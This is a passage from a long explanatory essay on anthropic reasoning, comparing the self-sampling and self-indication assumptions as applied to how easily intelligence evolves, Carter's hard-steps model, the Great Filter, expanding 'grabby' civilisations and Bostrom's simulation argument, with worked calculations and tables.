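Shulman and Bostrom use a bet to show how little other evidence would matter to someone who accepts SIA. Even if that evidence made hard evolution a trillion trillion times as probable as easy evolution, such a person should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve. The bet is worth taking at odds of better than a trillion to one, and the odds here would be about 10⁹⁷⁶ to one.

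The evidence from octopuses and crows therefore adds almost nothing for someone who accepts SIA, because their credence is already close to certainty. Under SSA, the same evidence raised a credence from 40% to 50%. Shulman called the result "almost an a priori argument", and he and Bostrom acknowledged that some people will object to drawing such strong empirical conclusions from so little evidence.

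The factor by which SIA favors easy evolution depends on how rare intelligence would be if evolution were hard. If intelligence arose on one life-bearing planet in a million, the factor would be about a million, and a person with very strong biological evidence for that view could still reasonably hold it. SIA counts most heavily against the hypotheses that make the evolution of intelligence most improbable, which are also the ones that would do the most damage to the evolutionary argument for AI.

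The factor applies whichever step is hard, because the expected number of civilisations is proportional to the chance of each necessary step, such as the origin of life, complex cells or the first neurons. If your credences about these steps are independent, your existence favours the easier view of each one separately, including the steps that concern thinking.

SIA thus gives premise 2 of the evolutionary argument far more support than its defenders sought. It does not support the premise that engineers will easily build what evolved easily. Nearly all the remaining doubt concerns that premise or the computing power needed to re-run evolution.

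### The log-uniform example again

Someone who spreads their credence evenly over the orders of magnitude of p from 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 starts with 0.1% in each of the thousand. Weighting by p makes each order of magnitude ten times as probable as the one below it, so the top one, from 0.1 to 1, gets 90% of the credence, the next gets 9% and the next 0.9%. Together these give 99.9% credence that p exceeds 0.001.

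The lower end of the range mattered a great deal under SSA, but under SIA someone who rules out values below 10⁻³⁰ also ends at 99.9%, because the lowest orders of magnitude have so little weight that including them in the prior makes no difference.

A prior can withstand the update only if it is extremely lopsided, with ten times as much credence in each order of magnitude as in the one above it. Over a thousand orders of magnitude, that means an initial credence of about 10⁻⁹⁹⁹ that intelligence evolves on more than a tenth of life-bearing planets. It is hard to see what could justify such confidence about a question in biology.

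The table compares the rules with the naive view, which treats Earth as a random draw from all planets with life. The last two rows use the animal traits discussed earlier and compare the hypothesis that each trait evolves on all relevant planets with the hypothesis that it evolves on 1% of them.

| | Naive sampling | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it compares | Share of life-bearing planets like Earth | Share of civilisations like ours | Number of civilisations like ours |
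| Weight given to p | p | 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ | N × p |
| Easy against hard evolution, in a vast universe | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 | 1 to 1 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 |
| Credence that p exceeds 0.001, from the log-uniform prior | 99.9% | 0.3% (no limit on planets) to 13% (10²² planets) | 99.9% |
| Echolocation | 100 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| A trait that makes intelligence ten times as likely | 100 to 1 | 11 to 1 | 100 to 1 |

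The last row shows that SIA restores the naive answer for helpful traits as well as for intelligence. If the trait evolves on every life-bearing planet instead of on 1%, there are 100 times as many civilisations with the trait in their past, however much it helped them.

Naive sampling and SIA give different results when hypotheses disagree about N. Someone who picks and examines one inhabited planet learns nothing about how many others there are. Under SIA, a theory with twice as many life-bearing planets gets twice the credence, if planets like ours are equally common among them. So a person who accepts SIA reaches the naive answer about p without overlooking the selection effect, but their reasoning also commits them to views about the size of the universe, and many objections to SIA concern those views.

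### Which observers count

Bostrom defines SIA in terms of observers in general, but only observers with the same evidence as you count towards n. SIA therefore does not favour a universe merely for having more observers. When you learn in God's Coin Toss that your room is one of the first ten, the 990 people in the other rooms stop counting. Suppose a theory predicts, besides civilisations like ours, a trillion others whose members live in dark oceans under ice and have never seen a star. Under SIA, the theory gets no extra credence for them, because we know that we are not among them.

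The misunderstanding comes from multiplying by r and then stopping, without finishing the version that adds SIA to SSA. Bostrom warned against this in 1996. Anyone who favours populous worlds because they themselves exist must also consider what else they know about themselves, which is usually a great deal.

So for evolution, q matters as well as p. The figures above assume that a civilisation is equally likely to have evidence like ours whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. But our evidence includes an empty sky and a planet that took about 4.5 billion years to produce us. If intelligence evolved quickly and reliably, most civilisations would appear on much younger planets, and q would fall as p rose. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the number of civilisations in our situation could therefore be greatest at some intermediate difficulty, where intelligence usually takes several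 billion years to evolve and sometimes fails to. In his slides, Shulman likewise says that SIA favours intelligence being as easy to evolve "as possible, subject to our data".

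## What the late date of human evolution shows

Under SSA, our existence is not evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, but the date of our arrival might be. Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, and the brightening Sun will probably end complex life here within another one or two billion. Observers could have arisen much earlier than we did, so under SSA the date counts as ordinary evidence, as echolocation does. In 1983 Carter argued from this late date that intelligent life must be very rare. Under SIA, the same date supports nearly the opposite conclusion.

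### Carter's argument

Carter compared three lengths of time: how long evolution would take on average to produce a scientific civilisation if its planet lasted for ever, how long it took on Earth, and how long is available before the Sun has burned its hydrogen. He put the time it took on Earth at a little under 5 billion years and the time available at about 10 billion. Nobody knows the average time.

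1. The average time depends on mutation and selection, and the Sun's lifetime depends on nuclear physics. Since nothing obvious connects the two, the average could be a million years or a trillion trillion, and it would be a surprising coincidence if it were close to 10 billion.
2. If the average were much shorter than a star's lifetime, most civilisations would appear while their stars were young. We did not, so it probably isn't much shorter.
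3. That leaves an average much longer than a star's lifetime, in which case most planets never produce a civilisation.
4. The few that do must succeed before their star fails, so their inhabitants will look back on a history roughly as long as a stellar lifetime. That is what we see.

Step 2 needs SSA, an assumption Carter states in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). In *Objective and subjective time in anthropic reasoning* (2007), he plotted when civilisations should appear if evolution needs no difficult steps, one, or two. If it needs none, they should appear mostly around young stars.

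The conclusion depends just as much on step 1. Someone with independent reasons to think that evolution takes 5 to 20 billion years on average could accept everything else and still reject the conclusion.

### One improbable event

In the simplest case, intelligence requires a single improbable event and everything else follows quickly. Let λ be the rate of that event per billion years, so that the average wait is 1/λ billion years. Suppose Earth is habitable for T = 5.5 billion years in all and the event came at t = 4.5.

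For the event to come at t, it must first fail to happen for that long, which has probability exp(−λt). The probability of an arrival around t is therefore proportional to λ exp(−λt). The probability of an arrival at any point in the window is 1 − exp(−λT). SSA asks what share of civilisations arrive when we did:

λ exp(−λt) / (1 − exp(−λT))

SIA asks how many civilisations arrive when we did. For a fixed number of planets this is proportional to the numerator alone, λ exp(−λt).

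| Average wait (billion years) | Chance of success within 5.5 billion years | Weight under SSA | Weight under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
| 1 | 99.6% | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 4.5 | 71% | 0.12 | 0.082 |
| 1,000 | 0.55% | 0.18 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00055% | 0.18 | 0.000001 |

Under both self-sampling and self-indication, the late date of human evolution is strong evidence against intelligence evolving very fast. An average wait of 500 million years fits that date hundreds of times worse than the best-fitting average does, because almost every civilisation would then have arisen long before 4.5 billion years had passed.

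SSA and SIA disagree about slow evolution. Under SSA, the weight levels off at 1/T, or 0.18, as the event becomes more improbable, so an average wait of a trillion years gets the same weight as one of a trillion trillion. Either gets about 1.6 times the weight of a 4.5-billion-year wait. Under SIA, the weight falls in proportion to the rate, and a 4.5-billion-year wait gets about 80 times the weight of a trillion-year wait. SIA gives the most weight to an average wait equal to our own, 4.5 billion years, which implies that a planet like Earth has a 71% chance of success. This is the intermediate difficulty that Shulman and Bostrom expected to get the most weight under SIA.

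A ratio of 1.6 to 1 is weak evidence for hard evolution, so Carter's conclusion under SSA depends mainly on the prior. Suppose someone spreads their credence evenly over the orders of magnitude of the average wait, from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10¹⁰ billion years. They initially have 70% credence that a planet like Earth has more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence. Under SSA, the date lowers this to 25%, almost entirely by ruling out the fast rates. Under SIA, it rises to 99%. The size of the universe doesn't affect the SSA figure here, because even the slowest rate in the range would produce many civilisations among 10²² planets.

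### Locks and hard steps

The evolution of intelligence may have required several hard steps. A hard step is a necessary evolutionary change whose expected waiting time is longer than the planet stays habitable. In Carter's model, the steps happen in order, and each has a constant chance per unit of time of happening once the previous one is complete.

*Must Early Life Be Easy?* (Hanson 1998) uses an analogy to show how such a history would look to observers who evolved in it. Someone has to open five locks by trial and error. The locks have from one to five dials, so they take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. With unlimited time, you could make a good guess at which lock was which from how long each one took in a single attempt.

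Suppose each person has one hour to open all five locks, and you hear only about the people who succeed. Shulman and Bostrom quote Hanson's times for one success: 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two shortest times are probably for the two easiest locks, but the other three are about the same, although one of those locks is a hundred times as hard as another. Even if the hardest lock took a million years on average, it would still take 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the successful runs.

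This happens because a lock that takes 100 hours on average is almost as likely to open in the last minute of the hour as in the first. When a very improbable event does happen within a short window, it is about equally likely to come at any point in it. A successful run of k hard steps therefore resembles k points dropped at random on a line and then read off in order. They cut the line into k + 1 pieces with the same average length, and the last piece is the time left over at the end. In a window of length T, the average date of the final step is

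T × k/(k + 1)

and the average gap between steps is T/(k + 1). The rates have cancelled out. Dates can therefore help to estimate how many hard steps there were, but not how hard they were.

Dividing the time that has passed by the time that remains gives an estimate of k. Carter originally thought that Earth had about 5 billion years behind it and 5 billion ahead, which gave one or two hard steps. After later climate work reduced the estimated time remaining to about 1 billion years, he revised his estimate to between four and eight, preferring five or six. Watson's (2008) best guess was four.

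The date of our arrival gives only a loose estimate of the number of hard steps. If 4.5 billion of 5.5 billion years have passed, five hard steps fit that date best under SSA, but every number from one to twelve has a likelihood within a factor of about 2.3 of the best. Very large numbers fit badly. Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps and 1.1 billion years remaining, only 21% (0.8⁷) of the planets where intelligence evolves would have produced it as early as Earth did. With a hundred hard steps, the figure would be about 2 in 10 billion.

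Shulman and Bostrom infer that luck cannot have sped up human evolution evenly through hundreds or thousands of improbable steps, and that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. For example, if there were five hard steps and the last has just finished, the other four should be scattered over the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of those four fell in the last 6 million years is about half a percent, and the chance that at least one fell in the last 600 million, roughly the period in which complex brains evolved, is about 44%.

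Evidence that evolution involved few hard steps is useful to someone forecasting AI, but intelligence could still be hard to evolve, because a single step can be arbitrarily improbable. Shulman and Bostrom also describe a kind of bad luck that could not be detected from the dates. Suppose nervous systems arise quickly on most planets, but the first design to appear prevents rivals from becoming established, and few designs can develop into human-level intelligence. Civilisations would then be rare, but those that existed would see nothing unusual in the timing of their own evolution.

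Under SIA, the same timetable points to easier steps. If there were five equally difficult steps, the best fit under SIA would be an average wait of 900 million years for each, which gives a planet like Earth a 73% chance of completing all five in 5.5 billion years. None of these would count as a hard step. Under SIA, the timetable favors this over five steps of a trillion years each by more than ten trillion to one, whereas under SSA it favors the trillion-year steps by 1.5 to 1.

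### How long Earth stays habitable

The estimate of k depends on a forecast of how long land plants will survive. As the Sun brightens, rain and rock remove carbon dioxide from the air faster, and in most models so far, land plants run out of it in about a billion years. Animals that depend on them would die too.

Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, modelled how long plants will survive, using recent evidence that rock weathering responds less to temperature than earlier studies assumed. In many of their runs, the fall in carbon dioxide slows and then reverses for a while, and plants survive for another 1.6 to 1.86 billion years until heat kills them. This result depends on the generous assumption that plants can live at up to 65 °C, which is based on a grass that survives repeated exposure to hot soil near geothermal springs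 when a virus-infected fungus colonises it. The 50 °C limit used in earlier work would shorten the longer lifespans by a few hundred million years. The model also treats the whole planet as a single average point.

If 4.4 billion habitable years have passed and 1.86 billion remain, the estimated number of hard steps, k, is about 2.4 instead of four or five. The chance that seven hard steps would be finished by now drops from Hanson's 21% to about 8%. Five hard steps still fit almost as well as three, so the new forecast lowers the best estimate without ruling out the old one. Graham and colleagues say that this literature relies on self-sampling. They suggest that fewer hard steps may mean intelligence is less rare, but warn that even one could make it extremely rare.

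Under SIA, the forecast hardly matters for estimating the rates, because the window T appears only in the denominator of the SSA formula and the SIA formula has no denominator. A longer future would make success on a planet like Earth more probable at any given rate, but our date of arrival would still be evidence for the same rates.

### Estimating the rates

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) fixed the number of transitions and estimated how long each takes on average, whereas Carter assumed that the steps were hard and estimated their number. One version uses three transitions: the origin of life 3.8 billion years ago, cells with nuclei 1.8 billion years ago, and intelligence now. In this version, Earth becomes habitable 4.2 billion years ago and stays habitable for 5.2 billion years.

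They gave each average wait a log-uniform prior from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10¹⁰ billion years, the same range as in the one-event example above. They then divided the probability of the observed dates by the probability that all the transitions finish in time, which extends the SSA calculation to several events.

| Chance that a planet like Earth completes all three transitions | Credence before the dates | Credence after |
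|---|---|---|
| More than 1% | 27% | 0.2% |
| More than 1 in 10¹² | 51% | 6% |
| More than 1 in 10²⁴ | 84% | 30% |

The last row implies 70% credence that the chance is below 1 in 10²⁴. The observable universe has about 10²⁴ stars, so on these assumptions we are probably alone in it.

This conclusion depends heavily on the prior, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge. The dates fit a very long wait and an extremely long one equally well, so they cannot determine how much credence to put on the extremely long ones. If the prior excluded average waits above about 250 billion years, the credence that a planet like Earth has more than a 1% chance of success would be 10%. With a ceiling of about 16 billion years, it would be 50%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such ceilings unrealistically low, because a transition that needs a particular combination of many chance events could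 take almost any length of time. Someone who thinks that selection usually builds such combinations gradually has reason to set the ceiling lower.

Evidence that a transition happened twice would help more than better dates in estimating how long it takes on average. Their calculation shows that even if we found complex cells from 3 billion years ago, the average wait for them could still be more than a trillion years. A second independent origin would rule out extremely long waits, which is also why the repeated evolution of animal intelligence is informative.

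The conclusion does not hold under SIA. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also did the calculation with SIA, multiplying each combination of rates by its probability of producing intelligent life, which cancels the division in their main calculation. The extremely slow rates dropped out, and nearly all the credence moved to rates that reliably produce intelligence. They cited SIA's other strange consequences, such as near-certainty that the universe is enormous, as reasons for caution, and did not try to settle which assumption is right.

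The SSA result also leads to a prediction that astronomers could check. Red dwarfs, the smallest and most common stars, last for about a trillion years. The chance of completing k hard steps grows as the kth power of the time available, so planets around red dwarfs should produce most civilisations if they are as hospitable as Earth. But we orbit a yellow star, so the model implies that something makes red dwarf planets more than 10,000 times less favourable. SIA gives no reason to expect this, because civilisations around red dwarfs are not in our situation.

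### Whether Earth caused the delay

Carter rejected fast evolution because he could think of no reason why humans would then have evolved so late. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose a reason in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They argue that Earth's surface could not support people or some of their ancestors for most of its history. Changes in conditions such as the oxygen level made one evolutionary step after another possible, and life took each step without needing extraordinary luck. On their account, humans evolved near the end of Earth's habitable life because the planet could not support them until then.

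Mills and colleagues concede that the hard-steps model has some support. The five transitions that its proponents most often name are spaced fairly evenly, about 840 million years apart on average. Each also seems to have happened only once, which biologists often take as a sign that it was improbable. But a trait can look unique because every other lineage that evolved it has died out. Mills and colleagues claim only to have a testable alternative, not to have falsified the model.

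Suppose the air first had enough oxygen for animals like us 800 million years ago, and the window for intelligence to evolve closes in another billion years. Intelligence then took 0.8 of the 1.8 billion years available. Under SSA, an average wait of 800 million years gets a weight of 0.51 and an almost infinite wait gets 0.56. The date no longer counts against evolution being fairly fast, but it doesn't support it either, and someone whose prior allows enormous waits will still take them seriously. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found much the same when they tested a late rise in oxygen. More than 60% of their credence stayed on rates that give intelligence less than a 1 in 10¹² chance.

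A stronger version of the hypothesis does better. If geology ensures that civilisations appear on planets like Earth between 4 and 5 billion years after the planets form, and are equally likely to appear at any time in that window, the SSA weight is 1. That beats a single hard step by 5.5 to 1 and five hard steps by about 2.5 to 1. Under SIA it beats them by far more, because nearly every such planet would produce a civilisation. Mills and colleagues base their case on geology and biology, not on a sampling rule, so it can survive under either SSA or SIA, but only SIA supports it overwhelmingly.

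If a delay in the build-up of oxygen explains the late date, Carter's coincidence returns in another form, because something must explain why the build-up took billions of years instead of ten million or ten trillion. Carter answered that living things produced the oxygen, so its rise was a consequence of a hard step in evolution. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add that any rival account also has to explain why the earlier transitions took so long. A defender of the delay could reply that geology and starlight are less independent of each other than evolution and starlight are. *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium* (2009), an earlier attack on Carter's premise that the biological and stellar timescales are unrelated, discusses one such link. If ultraviolet light from the star keeps life off the land until an ozone layer forms, the star helps determine when life can move onto land.

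### Life's early start

Life may have begun within about 500 million years of Earth's formation, and people often infer from this early date that life begins easily. *A Lonely Universe*, a commentary in *Inference* on the work of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, notes that its author and Tamara Davis argued in 2002 that the faster life began here, the more probable it is elsewhere.

Later authors found the evidence weaker. In the formula that Brewer and colleagues trace to a 2008 paper by Brewer, life has to begin before the observers who date it, so the window for its origin runs only to the present. If life began at 0.5 billion years and observers appeared at 4.5 billion, the evidence favors an average wait for life of 500 million years over an almost infinite one by about 3.3 to 1. In 2020 the astronomer David Kipping instead used the whole habitable period as the window. A simplified version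 of his formula gives a ratio of about 4 to 1 for a window of 5.5 billion years and 7 to 1 for one of 10 billion.

Brewer and colleagues show that the two formulas are compatible. Kipping's version includes the evidence of the present date as well as the date of life's origin, and Brewer's includes only the latter. Their own likelihood multiplies Kipping's by one more factor, the probability that life arises anywhere at all:

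(1 − exp(−NλT)) × λ exp(−λtₐ) / (1 − exp(−λT))

Here N is the number of habitable planets and tₐ is the date at which life began. As with the chance of intelligence, the new factor counts only against rates so low that probably nobody would exist. Brewer and colleagues conclude that life's early start does not rule out a universe in which life is rare.

All three formulas compare observers with other observers, as SSA does. Under SIA the likelihood is λ exp(−λtₐ), which is about 740 times higher for an average wait of 500 million years than for one of a trillion, so the pessimistic possibilities lose nearly all their weight. Brewer and colleagues derive a likelihood of this form in an appendix, from a rule that conditions only on the existence of someone with your memories. They reject its conclusion about the abundance of life as too presumptuous.

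Hard steps could also produce an early start to life. If there were five and the last is finishing now, the chance that the first happened within 500 million years is about 38%, however improbable that step was. Hanson therefore argued that the origin of life need not be easy. Graham and colleagues tested how early life would have to start to suggest that its origin was easy. The evidence allows a gap of 36 million to 800 million years between the start of habitability and the start of life. If there were five hard steps and a billion habitable years remain, even a 36-million-year gap is not surprising enough to show, at the usual 5% threshold, that the origin of life was easy. If there were two hard steps and 1.86 billion habitable years remain, a gap of less than about 80 million years would be surprising enough.

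## The empty sky and simulated observers

SIA counts only the civilisations whose evidence matches ours, and part of our evidence is that the sky looks empty. If intelligence evolved on most planets with life and even a few civilisations spread from star to star, one of them would probably have settled this part of the galaxy, perhaps including Earth, long before humans evolved. Very few civilisations would then see an empty sky, as we do. So SIA doesn't favour intelligence being as common as possible. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, Shulman broadly agreed that SIA points to something like the highest frequency of civilisations at which an empty sky would not be too surprising.

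How high that frequency is depends on what keeps civilisations from filling the sky.

### The Great Filter

In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) gave that name to the combined barriers that keep lifeless matter from becoming a civilisation visible across space. Some of the barriers may be behind us, such as the origin of life or of complex cells. Others may lie ahead, keeping civilisations like ours from spreading through space. Hanson thought that the standard accounts in biology, astronomy, physics and social science together implied a much smaller filter than the one we observe, so at least one of them had to be wrong.

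As before, let p be the chance that intelligence evolves on a life-bearing planet, and let e be the chance that a civilisation at our stage goes on to expand through space. The silence suggests that p × e is tiny, but not which of the two is. The filter is mostly behind us if p is tiny, and mostly ahead if e is.

In 2010 Katja Grace argued that SIA favours a late filter, meaning one still ahead of us. Hanson retold her argument in a blog post, *Very Bad News*, using her diagram of three possible worlds with three planets each. The filter comes before life in one world, before intelligence in another, and before space colonisation in the last. All three planets reach our stage in the last world, but only one does in each of the others. Three of the five planets at our stage are therefore in the late-filter world, so someone who began with equal credence in the three worlds should raise their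 credence in a late filter from 1/3 to 3/5.

The real numbers could be far more lopsided. Grace's thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), considers someone who thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that half the filter is ahead of us, and who otherwise expects the remaining barriers to stop at most nine civilisations in ten. She concluded that SIA would still make this person fairly confident of a large filter ahead. Suppose that one life-bearing planet in 10²² produces an expanding civilisation. If half the filter, measured in orders of magnitude, is ahead, one planet in 10¹¹ reaches our stage. If at most a tenfold barrier is ahead, no more than about one in 10²¹ does. The first case implies at least 10¹⁰ times as many civilisations like ours as the second, which turns odds of a billion to one against it into odds of at least ten to one in favour.

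Shulman and Bostrom give an example of their own, in which someone has only 0.1% credence that the explanation of the filter lets observers like us evolve reliably. Shulman and Bostrom say that SIA would raise this enough to displace the view that advanced life is extremely rare. They don't give the arithmetic, but it is short. Suppose intelligence arises on one life-bearing planet in a hundred if the filter is ahead, and on one in 10¹² if it is behind. Then

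posterior odds = (10⁻² / 10⁻¹²) × (0.001 / 0.999) ≈ 10⁷ to 1

The probability of a late filter rises from 0.1% to about 99.99999%. It would overtake the probability of an early filter even if a late filter implied only a thousand times as many civilisations as an early one.

### Survival, and AI that could cross space

Shulman and Bostrom mention three kinds of late filter, only one of which is a catastrophe: interstellar travel and communication may be practically impossible, civilisations may almost always destroy themselves first, or advanced civilisations may stop newcomers from doing anything easily detectable. SIA favours all three over an early filter, but it doesn't favour self-destruction over the other two, because each leaves about the same number of civilisations in our situation.

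For example, suppose the 0.1% consists of 0.05% for impossible travel, 0.04% for enforced quiet and 0.01% for self-destruction. After the update these become roughly 50%, 40% and 10%. The credence that nearly all civilisations destroy themselves has risen a thousandfold, which is alarming, but most of the credence is on explanations that would still allow people to live around the Sun for a very long time.

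The argument troubled Hanson, who had adopted self-indication partly because it blocks the doomsday argument and now saw it lead to another one. He wrote that he had "drastically" increased his estimate of existential risk and was far more eager to improve refuges.

Switching to SSA doesn't reliably avoid the problem either. Grace found that SSA also raises the estimated risk of extinction for some choices of its parameters, but not all. For example, it can do so through the doomsday argument if the reference class includes the vast populations that would live after an expansion.

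Grace argued that AI might overcome barriers to interstellar travel that stop biological creatures, so the empty sky combined with SIA should lower our credence in AI that powerful. Shulman and Bostrom note that the size of the reduction depends on what other explanations of the filter one has. The reduction applies only to AI that would spread visibly, not to human-level AI that never leaves its planet. An AI that destroyed its makers and then expanded could not be the filter, because it would be as visible as the people it replaced.

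### When the others could have started

Grace's three worlds have no dates. *SIA won't doom you*, a reply on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that every argument about the filter depends on time, and that we know roughly how old the galaxy is. Timing matters because if civilisations had only just begun to appear, none would have had time to reach us, and even a crowded galaxy could look empty without a late filter.

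Astronomy makes such a recent start hard to believe. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) points to Kepler-444, a star about 11 billion years old with five planets smaller than Earth. If planets that old took as long as Earth did to produce a technological species, the first such species could have appeared about 6.5 billion years ago. It would have had plenty of time to cross a galaxy, even at a small fraction of the speed of light.

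The better answer to the objection is to include the timing in the calculation, as the physicist S. Jay Olson did in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020). He assumed that ambitious civilisations appear at random places and that each spreads in all directions at the same fraction v of the speed of light, taking over every galaxy it reaches. He used a log-uniform prior for the unknown rate at which they appear.

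Let x be the average number of these civilisations that should have reached a typical place by now. Since they appear independently, the chance that none has reached it is exp(−x), which is also the share of the universe that is still empty. Civilisations like ours appear only in the empty part, and they presumably become more common in proportion to x, because the same conditions produce both kinds. The SIA weight is therefore

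x × exp(−x)

The log-uniform prior contributes a factor of 1/x, which cancels the x in front. This leaves the distribution exp(−x), whose mean is 1. So SIA leads us to expect that about one expanding civilisation has already reached a typical place like ours, although we know none has.

We would see such civilisations before they reached us, since light travels faster than they do. The region from which light has had time to arrive is 1/v³ times as large as the region from which an expansion has. For every civilisation that should have reached us, there are on average 1/v³ − 1 that we could see but that have not arrived. Olson's results follow:

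- expected number of visible civilisations = 1/v³ − 1
- chance that at least one is visible = 1 − v³

At half the speed of light, that is seven civilisations and a chance of 87.5%. At nine tenths of the speed of light, it is about 0.4 civilisations and 27%. These results don't depend on the details of the cosmology or the width of the prior. Even if the prior covers 10¹²² orders of magnitude, SIA narrows the rate for a given speed to a range of about three orders of magnitude.

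Olson found that precision suspicious. If the history of planet formation and the range of the prior don't matter, then the result depends almost entirely on SIA, which he called the weakest link in his argument. He would not be greatly surprised if SSA or another rule turned out to suit cosmology better.

### Slow ships and short futures

Olson had fixed the speed of expansion. In a follow-up, *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021), he and the philosopher Toby Ord left it open, along with the chance e that a civilisation like ours ever expands. They found that SIA divides the prior credence in each value of e by e, and in each speed v by v³, because the universe has room for more civilisations at our stage if expansions are rare or slow.

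Olson and Ord illustrate the effect on speed with someone who has heard two equally convincing lectures and is torn between top speeds of 0.1 and 0.9 times the speed of light. Under SIA, this person should be 99.9% confident of the lower speed. They treat this as a prediction engineers can test. Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny probes to other stars, aims for 0.2 times the speed of light, and Olson and Ord expect it to run into frustrating difficulties near that speed.

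The effect on e is grimmer because it lowers our estimated chance of survival. Suppose someone gives equal credence to a 90% and a 10% chance that a civilisation like ours survives to the point where it could expand. Dividing each credence by the corresponding chance makes the 10% figure nine times as probable as the 90% figure, so the overall estimate of survival falls from 50% to 18%. Olson and Ord show that the same adjustment applies to every independent hazard that all civilisations must pass, so nobody can attribute the whole shift to harmless causes such as a lack of interest in travel.

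A search of the sky could undo part of this. If astronomers surveyed the whole sky with instruments certain to spot any visible expansion, and found none, the credences about speed would return exactly to their starting values. If the survey could detect only half of visible expansions and found none, the 99.9% would fall to about 63%. No survey would change the estimate of e, which would return to its original value only if humanity began to expand, too late for the correction to be of much use. Olson and Ord leave open how many such civilisations existing telescope data would have revealed.

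### Grabby aliens and infected galaxies

In 2021, Hanson and three co-authors proposed a related model to explain why humans seem to have appeared so early. The hard-steps model implies that most civilisations should appear in the far future, around long-lived stars. Hanson and his co-authors suggested that by then "grabby" aliens, which expand and prevent others from evolving in the space they hold, will have filled the universe, so civilisations like ours can only appear early. They estimated that grabby aliens already control 40% to 50% of the universe.

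That puzzle depends on self-sampling and, like the one about red dwarfs, disappears under SIA. But SIA gives a separate reason to expect a partly filled universe. Olson's result doesn't depend on when civilisations tend to appear, so it holds for hard steps too, and averaging the empty share exp(−x) over his credences gives exactly one half. That share is close to the grabby estimate and doesn't rely on the hard-steps model that Mills and colleagues criticised.

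SIA differs from the model on quiet aliens, the civilisations that never expand. Hanson and his co-authors calculated that we should expect even one other quiet civilisation to have existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in ten thousand turn grabby. They found that depressing. SIA divides by e, the chance of turning grabby, so it gives extra credence to such low chances.

Kipping's June 2026 paper uses an even simpler model. A galaxy becomes "infected" when a self-spreading technology, such as a self-copying probe, arises there, and the infection then spreads outward at a constant speed. If infections can start from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, only one galaxy in a million needs to have started one for half the universe to be infected by now. Near the speed of light, one in a billion is enough.

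Kipping points out that SSA alone gives little reason to prefer any particular infected share of the universe, since observers exist only in the uninfected parts, however small. Under SIA he gets the same weight as Olson, x × exp(−x), which is greatest when x is 1 and 63% of the universe is infected. He then argues that SIA tacitly supports infections, because without them it would lead us to expect a crowded universe, which conflicts with the silence. He concludes that something has to suppress observers, but grants that infection isn't the only candidate.

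SIA favours a universe with many civilisations and no infections even more strongly than Kipping's half-infected one. Kipping assumes that a fixed proportion of civilisations start an infection. Suppose one in ten does. Then half-filling the universe with slow infections takes only about ten civilisations for every million galaxies. If instead nobody ever launches anything, and one star in a thousand at some time has a civilisation like ours, a galaxy of a hundred billion stars has about 100 million civilisations, a density 10¹³ times as high. Astronomers have searched so little of the galaxy for faint signals that they could easily have missed them all. Someone who gave this quiet universe one chance in a billion would favour it by ten thousand to one after the SIA update. Kipping's argument therefore leads back to Grace's late filter unless one is almost certain that some civilisations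 do launch.

### Simulated observers

Everything so far assumes that civilisations in our situation live on planets, under a real sky. Bostrom's simulation argument, from 2003, questions that. An advanced civilisation might have enough computing power to run detailed simulations of people like us. If so, at least one of three things is true:

1. Civilisations at our stage almost always die out before they gain that ability.
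2. Those that gain it almost never run many such simulations.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation ourselves.

Without SIA, the argument doesn't establish which possibility is true. Someone might reasonably think that simulated brains would not be conscious, or that nobody would bother to run them. SIA strongly favours the third possibility, because simulated people who see what we see could vastly outnumber the ones on planets. It turns even a small credence that such simulated people are possible, conscious and common into near-certainty.

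In *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, a post based on interviews with Shulman, Xu uses this reasoning against Grace's conclusion. If the filter lies ahead, hardly any civilisations expand or run simulations. Xu supposes that an expanding civilisation would create a trillion times as many simulated observers in each galaxy as the late-filter universe has natural ones. SIA then favours expansion with simulations over the late filter by a trillion to one. This is consistent with the empty sky, because people in a simulation see only the sky that the simulators give them.

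The table adds this possibility to the 0.1% example, again starting it at only 0.1%.

| | Starting credence | Observers in our situation (relative number) | Weight under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is rare | 99.8% | 1 | about 1 |
| Intelligence is common, but nobody expands | 0.1% | 10¹⁰ | 10⁷ |
| Some civilisations expand and run simulations | 0.1% | 10²² | 10¹⁹ |

With these figures, the late filter remains more probable only if a person starts out thinking it over a trillion times as likely as anyone running simulations on this scale. Xu and Shulman don't endorse SIA, but they argue that a person who lets it overrule the evidence about the filter has no good reason not to apply it to simulations too. Shulman and Bostrom add that SIA magnifies any small credence that simulators have vast resources, so the relative number in the bottom row has no obvious upper limit.

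The simulation result reverses Grace's conclusion about artificial intelligence. Advanced AI would make it easier to produce very large simulated populations, so Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA favours AI being feasible for this reason too, independently of the argument from evolution. They also say that the argument against AI able to cross space is arguably moot.

### How much of easy evolution survives

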